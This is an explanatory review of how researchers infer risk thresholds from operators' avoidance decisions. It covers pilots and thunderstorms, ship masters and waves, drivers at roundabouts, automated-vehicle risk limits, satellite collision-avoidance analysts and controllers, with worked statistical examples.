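An aircraft on a short regional route usually flies below the tops of thunderstorms, so its pilot cannot go over them. In *Convective Weather Avoidance Modeling in Low-Altitude Airspace*, Campbell and DeLaura (2011) built a version of the avoidance model for level flight between 10,000 and 24,000 feet around Chicago and New York. In this version, precipitation intensity was the best predictor, and storm height alone was a poor one. Adding other measures to intensity did not significantly improve the predictions. Controllers gave pilots so many shortcuts at these altitudes that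 Campbell and DeLaura had to classify all the flights by hand.

They also tested the existing version for departures on these flights. It underestimated how often the pilots would deviate, but on a separate set of flights it identified which encounters were more likely to cause a deviation about as well as the new version did. An analyst who applies a model to a new group of operators may therefore be able to keep its ranking of situations but need to set a new threshold.

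Arrivals are harder to interpret because traffic managers make many of the decisions. In the training data for *Evaluation of the Convective Weather Avoidance Model for Arrival Traffic* (Campbell, Matthews and DeLaura, 2012), managers made 541 of the 854 decisions to avoid weather, by rerouting, holding or slowing aircraft. Pilots made the other 313. A manager may also close a route long before any pilot is near the storm, so nobody learns whether pilots would have flown that route.

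On new days, pilots were about as likely to deviate as to fly on where the arrival model gave a 70% probability of avoidance. The model's probabilities may have been too high for pilots alone because it also counted managers' decisions as avoidance.

Using forecasts instead of observed weather made a much larger difference. About 70% of the avoidance decisions that the arrival model predicted from observed weather happened, compared with 38% from one-hour forecasts and 25% from two-hour forecasts. Campbell and colleagues attribute part of this fall to small errors in a storm's position, which affect these percentages more than they matter to a manager. Even so, a better model of pilots' behaviour would do little to improve two-hour predictions while the weather forecast remains the main source of error.

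### From the model to working decision aids

The best-known use of the model is the Route Availability Planning Tool, which contains the departure version of the avoidance map and forecasts whether storms will block particular departure routes. Prototypes in New York and Chicago let engineers adjust the avoidance threshold to the local airspace, because the setting that predicts best varies by location. *Convective Weather Avoidance Polygon (CWAP) Algorithm Improvements and Applications* (Bickmeier, DeLaura and Ishutkina, 2016) describes a further step that converts the grid of probabilities into outlines around the storms that pilots tend to avoid.

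As of January 2020 the model was also used in NASA's Dynamic Weather Routes system, in a prototype for arrival routes, and in a tool for estimating how weather affects traffic flow. Mattioli, Matthews and colleagues (2020) list these uses and the model's shortcomings in *Improvements to Convective Weather Avoidance Modeling Using Supervised Learning*. The model had been trained on only a few thousand hand-picked cases, it often relied on a hard cut-off between deviating and not deviating, and it used only two weather features.

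The replacement method treats a pilot's avoidance of weather as hidden and estimates its probability from large amounts of traffic data. A neural network then learns to predict avoidance from weather images. One version uses only the two radar measurements, and another adds information such as whether a storm is developing rapidly. The summary gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether the extra data help. The method removes the hard cut-off and most of the manual work, but more data of the same kind would not reveal what a pilot would have preferred to do.

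### What the pilot did and what the pilot wanted

The developers themselves, DeLaura, Crowe and colleagues, warn in *Comparing Convective Weather Avoidance Models and Aircraft-Based Data* (2009) that flight tracks may misrepresent pilots' preferences. Some pilots may have entered airspace they would rather have avoided, and others may have gone around airspace they could easily have crossed.

Matthews and DeLaura give an example from 1 June 2006, when two aircraft met the same storm at similar altitudes. One pilot's planned route ran along the length of the storm. Moving to its front edge added less than a minute and avoided several minutes of possible turbulence, so the pilot deviated. The other pilot had just left Chicago and was due to cross the storm at right angles. Going round it would have added a lot of time, and this pilot flew through, turning slightly to avoid the highest tops.

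The avoidance map rated the weather on both planned routes as very likely to cause a deviation. The second pilot could have had the same attitude to the risk of turbulence as the first and still have been right to go on, because the cost formula implies that a longer detour raises the threshold at which it is worth making.

Surrounding traffic sometimes leaves pilots no choice of route. On 14 July 2006, aircraft arriving in New York flew through weather above the 70% setting, while departing aircraft avoided weather below it. The arrivals had busy departure routes on both sides, but departing pilots could move fairly easily into neighbouring departure routes. An analyst who looked only at the weather would conclude that arriving pilots were more willing to take risks.

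The large group of pilots who avoided small storms or all weather probably also reflects the influence of air traffic control, since many of them were flying where controllers imposed few restrictions. To compare pilots who faced similarly burdensome detours, an analyst would also need to know which detours controllers would have approved, which is hard to reconstruct.

### Why a probability of avoidance is not a probability of harm

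An avoidance probability of 80% means that about 80% of pilots turn away from such weather, not that 80% of those who continue come to harm. The number depends on the pilots as well as the storm, so if an airline told its crews to be more careful, the probabilities would rise even if the storms stayed the same.

In the logistic model, a pilot with a risk threshold of 1% and a consistency β of 2 detours 80% of the time when the risk is 2%. A pilot with the same consistency and a threshold of 0.1% detours 80% of the time when the risk is 0.2%. These two pilots would have identical avoidance maps, although one accepts ten times as much risk as the other. The map can show how the danger compares with what pilots tolerate, but finding the threshold requires a separate measurement of the danger.

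DeLaura, Crowe and colleagues began to measure this in the summer of 2008. They sent an instrumented business jet on four flights in and around thunderstorms, and compared the turbulence it recorded with the avoidance probabilities along its track. The comparison showed that pilots do tend to avoid rougher air. Moderate turbulence, in which walking is difficult, occurred only where the probability exceeded 70%, and light turbulence generally became more common as the probability rose.

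The relationship was loose, though. The jet met nothing worse than moderate turbulence, even inside storms with tops above 50,000 feet. Before entering one line of storms, the research pilot said an airline crew would have gone round it, but he found the turbulence milder than expected. The map also gave similar probabilities, from about 40% to 80%, to the turbulent air under anvils and the smooth air in the rain behind the storms. Four flights on two days are too few to show how often severe turbulence occurs, and the crew turned back from one storm when the jolts grew stronger.

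It is also unclear from these results which harm the pilots were avoiding. DeLaura and colleagues suggest that expecting moderate or even light turbulence may be enough to make a pilot deviate. In that case, the detours show how much extra fuel and time pilots will use to get a smooth ride, and perhaps to avoid hail and lightning. An analyst who treated the same detours as a response to the risk of a crash would infer a threshold that is far too low.

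The 70% setting is the share of pilots who must be likely to turn away before the software treats the airspace as avoided, and it is not a risk threshold either. Matthews and DeLaura chose it using a score that divides the correct predictions of deviation by the sum of correct predictions, false predictions and misses. The score therefore penalises a false prediction as much as a miss. For a traffic manager, a false prediction could close a usable route, and a miss could leave a line of aircraft needing new routes at short notice. The flight records don't show that these are equally bad. The developers had recognised the problem in 2008, when they wrote that no model is objectively best until someone decides how bad each type of error is.

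### Container ships and car carriers in the North Pacific

A ship's master can plan around a storm days before meeting it. *Analysis of Satellite AIS Data to Derive Weather Judging Criteria* (Fujii, Hashimoto and Taniguchi, 2017) compared what masters said about winter crossings of the North Pacific with where ships went. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, was preparing stability rules that could restrict where some ships may sail in bad weather. To predict the effect of such rules, the researchers wanted a simulation that chose routes as masters do.

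The researchers first interviewed masters who had commanded container ships or car carriers, two types that can roll violently in certain waves. The masters said they normally sailed container ships without restriction in waves of up to 5 metres. They chose routes where the forecast did not exceed 6 metres, but sometimes went through waves of 7 or 8 metres. They found car carriers difficult to sail in waves above 4 metres.

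The researchers then used satellite records of ships' broadcast positions from December 2015 to February 2016 to estimate where each ship was every three hours, and looked up the wave height there. The last two rows of the table below follow from their counts of positions at each wave height.

| | Container ships | Car carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 275 | 37 |
| Masters' usual criterion | 5 m | 4 m |
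| Average wave height met | 3.5 m | 3.1 m |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 4.8 m | 4.0 m |
| Positions above the criterion | 14% | 15% |
| Positions more than 1 m above the criterion | 4% | 4% |

The ships' tracks fit the masters' account in several ways. Car carriers met lower waves than container ships, and both types were seldom in waves much above the masters' criteria. Eastbound ships crossed near 40° north, while westbound ships went either through the Bering Sea or much further south, as the masters had described. Masters also said they avoided waves from straight ahead, and the waves that ships met from ahead were about 5% lower than average, while those from behind were about 5% higher.

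Fujii and colleagues take the match between each criterion and the average plus one standard deviation as support for the 5-metre and 4-metre figures. The support is weak, because there is no particular reason why a master's limit should lie one standard deviation above the average. The calculated limit also depends on sea conditions. In a calmer winter, the same masters would have met lower waves, and the limit would have come out lower. The many positions add less evidence than they seem to, because each crossing supplied dozens of them, often from the same storm.

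The same difficulty affects the main disagreement between interviews and tracks. In the north-eastern part of the ocean, which includes the Gulf of Alaska, ships met waves about half a metre higher than on the crossing as a whole. Fujii and colleagues suggest that masters temporarily relaxed their criteria there, to about 5.5 metres for container ships and 5 metres for car carriers. Or the sea may have been rougher there, with fewer ways round it. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need the wave heights on the routes the masters turned down, but the study compared only the waves on the routes they took.

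The masters' 6-metre limit applied to forecast waves, and they chose a route from forecasts about a week before sailing, often with advice from a routing service. A master whose ship met 7-metre waves may have expected 5-metre waves, so the positions in waves above 6 metres don't prove that masters broke their limit. The tracks therefore reflect both the forecasts and the masters' caution.

Masters can also protect a ship without changing its route. They said that they reduced engine power in rough seas, and ships, especially car carriers, did go more slowly in higher waves from ahead. But waves slow a ship even at constant power, and an analyst cannot separate the two effects using the position records. An analyst who looked only at routes could mistake a master who reduced power for one who accepted the full risk.

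Like the wind limits for small aircraft, these wave heights are not probabilities of harm. They would also be more reliable as limits on waves if they came from crossings on which a master accepted, say, an extra day at sea to avoid 6-metre waves, because an average over the whole winter hides such choices.

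## What have decisions to avoid collisions shown?

Researchers have tried to find the point at which drivers, air traffic controllers and satellite operators act to avoid a collision. Their answers depend heavily on how they measure danger and whose decisions they study. The time available also varies widely. Drivers may have only a second or two to avoid another car, controllers have several minutes to keep two aircraft apart, and satellite operators may have a day or two to move out of the path of a piece of debris.

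### Drivers at a roundabout

Crashes are too rare to show how drivers respond to danger at a particular junction, so traffic researchers study near misses. Their usual measure is *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if each kept its current speed and direction. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary car 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

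*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) describes earlier work that inferred drivers' limit from the shortest time to collision when they braked at the last moment, but this shows only how late drivers are willing to brake. Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety*, looked for a change from routine to defensive driving in drone recordings of a single-lane roundabout.

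They treated each car's movement over the next second as a choice between nine options, which combine three speeds (slower, the same or faster) with three directions (left, straight on or right). The recordings contained 46,120 such choices. In 2,045 of them, the car was on a collision course with another vehicle, so its time to collision could be calculated.

The model assumes two hidden classes of driving. In the routine class, drivers keep to their path and avoid slowing down unnecessarily. In the defensive class, they brake or turn in response to the other vehicle. Nobody labels the choices as routine or defensive. The model estimates how drivers in each class behave, and how likely a driver is to be in the defensive class at a time to collision of *T* seconds:

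$$P(\text{defensive})=\sigma\Big(\frac{b}{T}+a\Big)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the logistic model for yes-or-no decisions. *b* measures how strongly a short time to collision makes drivers drive defensively, and *a* sets how cautious they are when they are not on a collision course.

Al-Haideri and colleagues read several possible thresholds from this curve. The most important are the *inflection point*, where the probability changes fastest, and the *crossover point*, where routine and defensive driving are equally likely. They also repeated the analysis with a more complex measure, MTTC2, which allows for the vehicles' acceleration and changes of direction. The table gives the results in seconds, with the cut-offs from a purely statistical method in the last row:

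| | Time to collision, conflicts only | Time to collision, all driving | MTTC2, conflicts only | MTTC2, all driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection point | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Crossover point | 1.99 | 6.29 | 1.46 | 34.41 |
| Statistical cut-off | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The inflection point for time to collision stayed between about 0.8 and 1.1 seconds, whether or not the data included ordinary driving. The crossover point moved much more, rising from 1.5 to 34 seconds for MTTC2. Taken literally, the higher figure would mean that half of drivers were driving defensively when a collision was still 34 seconds away.

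### Testing the explanation for the 34 seconds

Al-Haideri and colleagues tentatively suggest that a threshold appears only when drivers can process the measure of danger. Drivers can easily judge whether their current speed would lead to a collision, but they may be unable to combine speed, acceleration and curvature in ordinary traffic. In a real conflict they concentrate harder, which would explain why MTTC2 gave a plausible crossover point there. However, the recordings don't measure drivers' attention.

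The formula offers a simpler explanation. Routine and defensive driving are equally likely when *b*/*T* + *a* is zero, so the crossover point is −*b*/*a*. For MTTC2 in the full data, *b* is 1.33 and *a* is only −0.051, and dividing by a number so close to zero makes the result very unstable. The published coefficients give 26 seconds, not 34. Changing *a* by 0.012, less than its standard error, would account for the difference. If *a* were slightly above zero, there would be no crossover point.

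The full data push *a* towards zero because about 96% of the choices come from cars that are not on a collision course. For those cars, the probability of defensive driving depends only on *a* and is 49% in the MTTC2 model. Slowing and steering are normal at a roundabout, so much of this "defensive" driving may not be defensive. If so, the crossover point mostly reflects how cars move when there is no conflict.

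There may be a numerical problem too. Al-Haideri and colleagues refitted the model to ten random samples, each containing 80% of the data. Six samples gave an MTTC2 crossover point between 4.7 and 6.5 seconds, and four gave one between 20 and 38 seconds. If *b* stayed near 1.33, *a* must have differed by at least 0.13 between the two groups, about nine times its standard error. Samples that share most of their data should not differ that much, and limits on drivers' attention would not explain the split, so the fitting procedure may have been settling on two different solutions.

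Al-Haideri and colleagues also consider the shape of the road. Cars on a roundabout constantly change speed and direction, so MTTC2 could indicate a collision course when the driving is safe. This may distort some values, but MTTC2 indicated slightly fewer collision courses than time to collision (1,935 against 2,045), so it did not add a large number of false conflicts overall.

The stable inflection points do not establish that drivers have a threshold, because a curve of this form has a steepest point whenever *b* is positive, even if drivers become careful gradually. Including time to collision in the model improved the fit considerably, so drivers clearly do respond to it. But when Al-Haideri and colleagues tested for an abrupt change at a threshold, they found no significant evidence of one, which they attributed to small samples. Driving therefore seems to change fastest at times to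 collision of 0.8 to 1.1 seconds, but drivers may start to take care well before then.

### Statistical thresholds for near misses

The cut-offs in the last row of the table come from *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that uses fairly rare events to estimate how often much rarer ones occur. Analysts fit a curve to the conflicts with a time to collision below some cut-off, then extend the curve to a time of zero, which means a crash. They choose the cut-off to suit the curve, without considering how drivers behave at that point.

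Among cars on a collision course, the statistical cut-off of 1.57 seconds lies between the inflection and crossover points. Al-Haideri and colleagues see this as a tentative sign that drivers become more careful at about the point where conflicts become rare. The two kinds of threshold can still classify the same situation differently. A driver following closely in slow traffic may fall below the cut-off without being in much danger, while one who has to brake hard at 2 seconds stays above it. The statistical cut-off is useful for estimating how often crashes will happen, but a designer who wants a warning to sound when drivers would react needs to know how drivers behave.

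Neither kind of threshold is a probability of harm. At a time to collision of 1 second, a crash follows only if nobody brakes or turns, and somebody nearly always does. If 1 in 10,000 such encounters ended in a crash, a driver who became defensive at 1 second would be acting at a 0.01% risk of a crash. Extreme value theory could help estimate that crash rate, so the two methods might be more useful together.

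### A maximum risk for automated vehicles

An automated vehicle can calculate the risk of each possible path, so its designers can give it a risk limit directly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that uses such a limit. At each step, the software generates many possible paths and multiplies the probability of a collision on each by the harm that collision would do. Harm is measured as the probability of a serious injury, from 0 to 1, which the researchers estimated from US crash records using the vehicles' masses and speeds and the angle of impact.

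The software discards every path whose risk exceeds the *maximum acceptable risk*, then chooses from the rest by weighing risk against comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the limit, it considers only risk. The vehicle therefore uses both a fixed limit and a trade-off between risk and other goals, whereas either one alone could explain the pilot's choice between three routes.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) simulates a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. With no risk limit, the car overtakes, because it accepts more risk the further its speed falls below the target. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, it stays behind the scooter. Geisslinger chose that figure only to illustrate the method.

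*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), from the same research at the Technical University of Munich, applies the kind of risk–benefit analysis used to approve medicines to find a risk figure that people might accept. It compares automated vehicles with other forms of transport and accounts for ethical and psychological effects on what people will accept. Geisslinger says the method uses the human driver as a benchmark, together with studies of acceptance.

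This method takes only an overall level of safety from human driving and does not infer a threshold from drivers' decisions. This matters because an accident rate includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones and never weighed the risk against anything. It also leaves out what drivers gave up to avoid other crashes. Geisslinger and colleagues call the safety of human drivers only an initial indication of an acceptable level, since people expect automated vehicles to be much safer, and they leave the final value to social agreement. They also note that human drivers act mostly on instinct, which is a reason to doubt that drivers' behaviour reflects a considered trade-off.

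A limit on each path also has to be converted to an hourly rate before it can be compared with an accident rate. In the scooter example, the planner looks 2 seconds ahead, and an hour contains 1,800 such periods. A car that was always at the limit of 1 in 10 million would therefore cause a serious injury about once every 5,600 hours, far more often than human drivers do. A real car would be well below the limit most of the time, so its safety would also depend on how often it came close to the limit.

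Geisslinger tested several limits in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, using a planner that otherwise took no account of risk. Some of the scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so the risks are much higher than in everyday driving:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk per planning step |
|---|---|
| No limit | 10.8 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.1 in 100,000 |
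| 1 in 100,000 | 7.3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8.6 in 100,000 |

Every limit reduced the average risk, but the strictest ones reduced it less than a limit of 1 in 10,000, possibly because the planner plans only a short way ahead. Avoiding a small risk now may leave the car with worse options a few seconds later. Geisslinger found that when the planner planned only 1 second ahead, it could not properly assess the risk of overtaking. The other simulated road users also did not react to the car, whereas real drivers might slow down or make room. Still, a designer cannot assume that halving the limit will make a vehicle safer.

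The choice of risk measure matters here too, as it did for pilots and turbulence. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that a path with a small chance of a collision can be acceptable under a rule that allows a probability of up to 0.001, yet rank below another path when only the worst case counts. No path was best under every measure and limit.

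It also matters whose risk the limit covers. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes an automated car that overtakes through another car's blind spot and cuts in front of it. The manoeuvre may be safe, but it can frighten the people in the slower car. For its maximum acceptable risk, the Munich algorithm adds up possible collisions only from the automated vehicle's point of view, so it could miss such effects on others.

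### Thirty close approaches in orbit

When another object is due to pass near a satellite, the operator receives a series of messages with the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in both positions and the probability of collision. Moving the satellite uses fuel and interrupts its work, while a collision could destroy it. Many organisations use a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 as the threshold for moving. In the cost formula, this means they treat a collision as 9,999 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre.

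Some companies, including SpaceX, automate collision-avoidance decisions with a probability threshold, but many organisations still rely on analysts who are on call day and night. Relying on analysts is becoming harder as orbits fill up. More than 43,000 close approaches with a collision probability above 1 in a million already occur in low orbit each month. In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how analysts decide and whether software could make the same decisions.

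Researchers gave 30 close approaches to six analysts from the German, Korean and European space organisations and two companies, HawkEye 360 and GMV. The cases came from a European Space Agency competition, and the researchers made them riskier, so that many had a collision probability near 1 in 10,000. Each analyst had to decide at least a day and a half before the closest approach whether to move the satellite ("go") or not ("no-go").

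The number of go decisions ranged from 1 to 17. One organisation used a probability threshold of 1 in 1,000 and the other four used 1 in 10,000, which explains some of the spread. Ravi and colleagues call the analyst with a single go decision highly conservative, but that analyst was reluctant to move the satellite and so accepted the most collision risk.

Agreement between pairs of analysts ranged from 37% to 87%. If two analysts differ only in their thresholds, they rank the events in the same order of danger, and the bolder one chooses a manoeuvre only when the more cautious one does too. Analysts 4, 5 and 6 fit this pattern exactly. They chose 11, 5 and 1 manoeuvres, and their agreement (80% between 4 and 5, and 87% between 5 and 6) is the highest possible with those totals.

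The decisions of analysts 3 and 4 do not fit a shared ranking of the events. Analyst 3 chose to move in 14 of the 30 events and analyst 4 in 11, so with a shared ranking they would have agreed on 27. They agreed on only 11, and both chose to move in just three. Analyst 1, who chose the most manoeuvres, decided against moving in the one event where analyst 6 chose to move. Changing these analysts' thresholds would not make their decisions match, because they disagreed about which events were dangerous.

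Much of the disagreement was about uncertainty. If a satellite's position is very uncertain, the calculation spreads its possible locations over a large volume, which can make the collision probability look low. Better tracking might then raise it. Analyst 4 sometimes moved the satellite for that reason, while analyst 2 treated high uncertainty as a reason not to move. Analyst 1 would move after a sudden rise in the probability, even if it was still below the threshold. Analyst 3 sometimes didn't move when the probability was above the threshold, if the predicted distances were stable.

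All the analysts had the same files, so private information about the events cannot explain the differences. Company practice might explain them, but six people from five organisations are too few to separate it from personal judgement. The analysts also knew that no real satellite was at risk, and Ravi and colleagues had chosen hard cases. Everyday decisions probably vary less, since the analysts tended to agree about events they considered uncritical.

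### Models built from the analysts' decisions

Ravi and colleagues wrote a set of rules for each analyst that reproduced all 30 of that analyst's decisions. Analyst 6 needed only one rule, which was to move if any of the last three messages gave a collision probability above 1 in 1,000. Analyst 3 needed five rules that combined probability, distance and uncertainty. The researchers wrote the rules to fit these decisions, so a perfect match is not surprising, and they did not test the rules on new decisions by the same analysts.

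In a test on 1,600 simulated events, the rules were right 60% to 69% of the time. A decision counted as right if it was to move when the objects would otherwise have passed within 50 metres of each other, or not to move when they would not have. The test therefore measures how well the rules predict collisions, not whether the analysts would have made the same choices.

A neural network trained on 6,400 other simulated events did much better, with an accuracy of 88%. But it had learned from simulated collisions, not analysts' decisions, and it hardly used the collision probability, which most of the analysts considered central. Half the simulated events were collisions, whereas real collisions are extremely rare, so the 88% does not show how many needless manoeuvres the network would lead to in practice.

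The network matched the analysts' own decisions on the 30 events between 50% and 77% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often software that never moved the satellite would have matched them:

| Analyst | Go decisions out of 30 | Match with the network | Match with never moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 9 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 14 | 53% | 53% |
| 4 | 11 | 70% | 63% |
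| 5 | 5 | 70% | 83% |
| 6 | 1 | 77% | 97% |

The network agreed with only two of the six analysts more often than a rule of never moving would have. Its highest agreement was with analyst 6, but never moving would have agreed with that analyst 20 percentage points more often. Overall agreement is therefore a poor test of whether software has learned an operator's threshold when the operator seldom acts.

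Ravi and colleagues also tried to combine the analysts' decisions into a single decision for each event, which could serve as a target for training software. They weighted each decision by how critical and how clear the analyst considered the event, and merged the weights using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. Combining all six analysts' decisions gave two go decisions, 26 no-go and two undecided. Leaving out analyst 6 gave six go decisions and 24 no-go.

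The weights favour not moving. If two analysts both find an event potentially critical and hard to judge, and one chooses to move while the other does not, the method gives no-go twice as much support as go. Whoever sets the weights therefore partly sets the threshold, even though the software appears only to summarise the analysts' decisions.

### What satellite operators report in surveys

Surveys also show that operators' thresholds vary widely. SpaceNews reports that operators in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same point on Earth, use miss-distance thresholds from 1,000 to 15,000 metres and collision-probability thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 billion. These are stated thresholds, and the lowest probability is hard to take as a real trade-off between collision risk and the cost of a manoeuvre. If losing a satellite costs $500 million, an operator who moves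 it at a risk of 1 in 1 billion must think a manoeuvre costs only about 50 cents.

Debris from a collision would add to its cost, and some manoeuvres may be almost free if the operator can combine them with routine corrections to the orbit. But such a low probability may only prompt a closer look, or operators may distrust the calculation. The same survey found that typical tracking data was not accurate enough for the way operators used it. Before inferring a cost ratio from a threshold, an analyst should find out what the operator does when it is crossed.

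Governments also disagree about encounters. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes one that China and the United States viewed differently, and argues that a system for avoiding collisions would have to reconcile operators' differing tolerance for risk. An international standard, ISO's *Space systems* (2026), now covers the criteria for planning avoidance manoeuvres and communication between operators. If operators adopt it, their decisions may become more alike, but later records will partly reflect the standard rather than the operators' own judgement.

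### Air traffic controllers and look-ahead time

Rules already require air traffic controllers to keep aircraft a set distance apart, usually 5 nautical miles at cruising altitude unless the aircraft are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. Traffic records can still show how early controllers step in and how much extra room they leave. In an agent-based model, which simulates individual aircraft and controllers, researchers can calibrate the controllers' look-ahead time from recorded traffic and take their safety distance from interviews. Only the look-ahead time is then revealed by behaviour rather than stated by controllers.

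Neither number is a risk threshold by itself. Suppose two aircraft are predicted to pass 8 miles apart, and the error in that distance has a standard deviation of 0.3 miles for every minute of look-ahead. With 10 minutes to go, the chance that they will come within 5 miles is about 16%. With 5 minutes to go, it is about 2%. A controller who separates them at 5 minutes is therefore acting on a much smaller risk than one who separates them at 10.

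An error in the interview answers can also distort the look-ahead time. If controllers say they use 5 miles but in practice step in whenever aircraft would pass within 8, the simulated controllers will leave alone many pairs that real controllers separate. The calibration may then compensate by making the simulated controllers look further ahead. Pilots' stated weather minimums proved a poor guide to their behaviour, so it would be safer to estimate both numbers from the traffic, by comparing the pairs of aircraft that controllers separated with those they left alone at each predicted distance and look-ahead time.

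### Rare collisions and different amounts of time

Collisions are so rare that the risk estimates behind the thresholds of drivers, satellite analysts and controllers are hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that a collision probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000, an analyst would need about 30,000 comparable encounters in which nobody took evasive action and no collision occurred. Much of the research therefore measures time or distance instead of collision probability.

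Risk thresholds inferred from drivers' behaviour can reflect attention and reaction time as much as willingness to take risks. Al-Haideri and colleagues cite typical human response times of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, about as long as the times to collision at which driving changed fastest. A driver who notices a danger with 2 seconds left before impact and takes 1 second to respond will seem to have accepted the risk until 1 second before impact.

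Satellite analysts have time to think, but they can also wait for better data. In real records, a no-go decision two days before a close approach may mean only that the analyst wanted to see the next message. If the collision probability then falls, the satellite never moves, and the analyst looks more tolerant of risk than they were. Researchers should therefore use the decision at the last moment when a manoeuvre was still possible, as Ravi and colleagues tried to do by fixing the decision time.

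It is also easier to work out what would have happened if a satellite had not moved than if a driver or pilot had not acted. Debris does not react, so later tracking can often show how close it would have come to the satellite's original orbit. On the road, the other driver might have braked, and in the air, the other pilot or an on-board alarm might have prevented the collision. Satellite records could therefore show fairly directly how many manoeuvres were needless, although analysts acted only after a warning of a possible collision.

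## What does a threshold mean when operators had already been warned?

Other operators besides satellite analysts also act after warnings. Ship masters have forecasts, pilots have weather radar, and air traffic controllers have conflict alerts. A *warning* here means any alert, forecast or advisory that reached the operator before the decision. Someone inferring a threshold who leaves out the warning makes the same mistake as someone who overlooks the operator's other private information. But warnings differ usefully from a pilot's view of a storm because their accuracy is often on record and a designer can keep, change or replace them.

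### One threshold, two switching points

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied operators in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms who examine a process when an automatic monitor raises an alarm. They modelled the alarm and the operator as two detectors with noisy, partly correlated evidence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain that a rational operator in such a model should use two response criteria, requiring less evidence of their own to act after an alarm than without one.

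Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. The odds of harm after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hazard is real divided by its probability if the situation is harmless.

Suppose 1% of the storms on a route are dangerous. A warning system catches 90% of the dangerous storms and gives false alarms for 5% of the harmless ones. The pilot detours when the risk reaches 5%. Suppose also that the pilot's other evidence is independent of the warning, both among dangerous storms and among harmless ones.

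Before any evidence, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. A warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, and the absence of one has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 18\approx 0.182\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{1}{99}\times 0.105\approx 0.00106$$

These are risks of 15.4% after a warning and 0.11% without one. The pilot's threshold of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, or 0.0526. To reach it, the other evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 0.0526/0.182, or 0.29, after a warning and 0.0526/0.00106, or 49.5, without one.

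A ratio below 1 is evidence of safety, so the warned pilot will detour unless the view from the cockpit is at least 3.5 times as typical of a harmless storm as of a dangerous one. The unwarned pilot will fly on unless the view is about 50 times as typical of a dangerous storm as of a harmless one. With no warning system, the pilot would need a ratio of 5.2 to detour.

Suppose an analyst has all the pilot's other evidence but leaves out the warning. The analyst's odds at the two switching points are 0.29/99 and 49.5/99, so the same 5% threshold looks like 0.29% in warned cases and 33% in unwarned ones. The first figure implies that the pilot considers a missed storm 342 times as bad as a wasted detour, and the second implies only twice as bad, when the true ratio is 19. If the analyst fits a single logistic curve to all the cases, the pilot will also look inconsistent.

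An analyst who knows the warning's accuracy can correct for this by adding 2.89 (the logarithm of 18) to the log odds of harm in warned cases and subtracting 2.25 in unwarned cases. But the correction depends on the independence assumption. If the warning system sounds whenever a radar echo exceeds a certain strength, and the pilot can see the same echo, the warning adds no information. An ideal pilot would switch at the same echo strength with or without the warning, and adding 2.89 would overstate the risk in every warned case. If the record is large enough, it is safer to measure how often harm followed in cases with the same echo and the same warning.

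### How far do people shift?

An ideal operator uses one criterion when there is a warning and another when there is not, and sets them further apart the more accurate the warnings are. If the warnings are worthless, the operator uses a single criterion. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues review experiments in which people moved their criteria in the right direction but not far enough.

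Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall in three experiments with a total of 113 participants, mostly young adults. The participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, with and without an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. A supplement to a later study, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, gives the ideal cut-off *k* when both errors are equally bad:

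$$k=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here *d′* is the person's own sensitivity, and *p* is the probability that the image is orange given the aid's answer. For a typical sensitivity of 2, the ideal cut-offs after "orange" and "blue" are −1.3 and +1.3, which are 2.6 standard deviations apart. Participants' actual cut-offs were 1.26 to 1.33 standard deviations apart, about half the ideal gap.

The aid raised their accuracy from about 84% to 90%, but they would have done better to copy it every time. In two of the experiments the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but this gave no detectable benefit.

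Suppose the pilot likewise gives the warning half its proper weight, so that a likelihood ratio of 18 has the effect of its square root, 4.2. The pilot's threshold is still 5%, but the analyst could find any of these values:

| Pilot's use of the warning | Analyst's treatment of it | Threshold in warned cases | Threshold in unwarned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | Left out | 0.29% | 33% |
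| Full weight | Full weight | 5% | 5% |
| Half weight | Left out | 1.2% | 14% |
| Half weight | Full weight | 18% | 1.7% |

In the last row, the analyst corrects perfectly for the warning, but the pilot uses it imperfectly. The errors are now reversed, so the pilot looks bold after a warning and timid without one.

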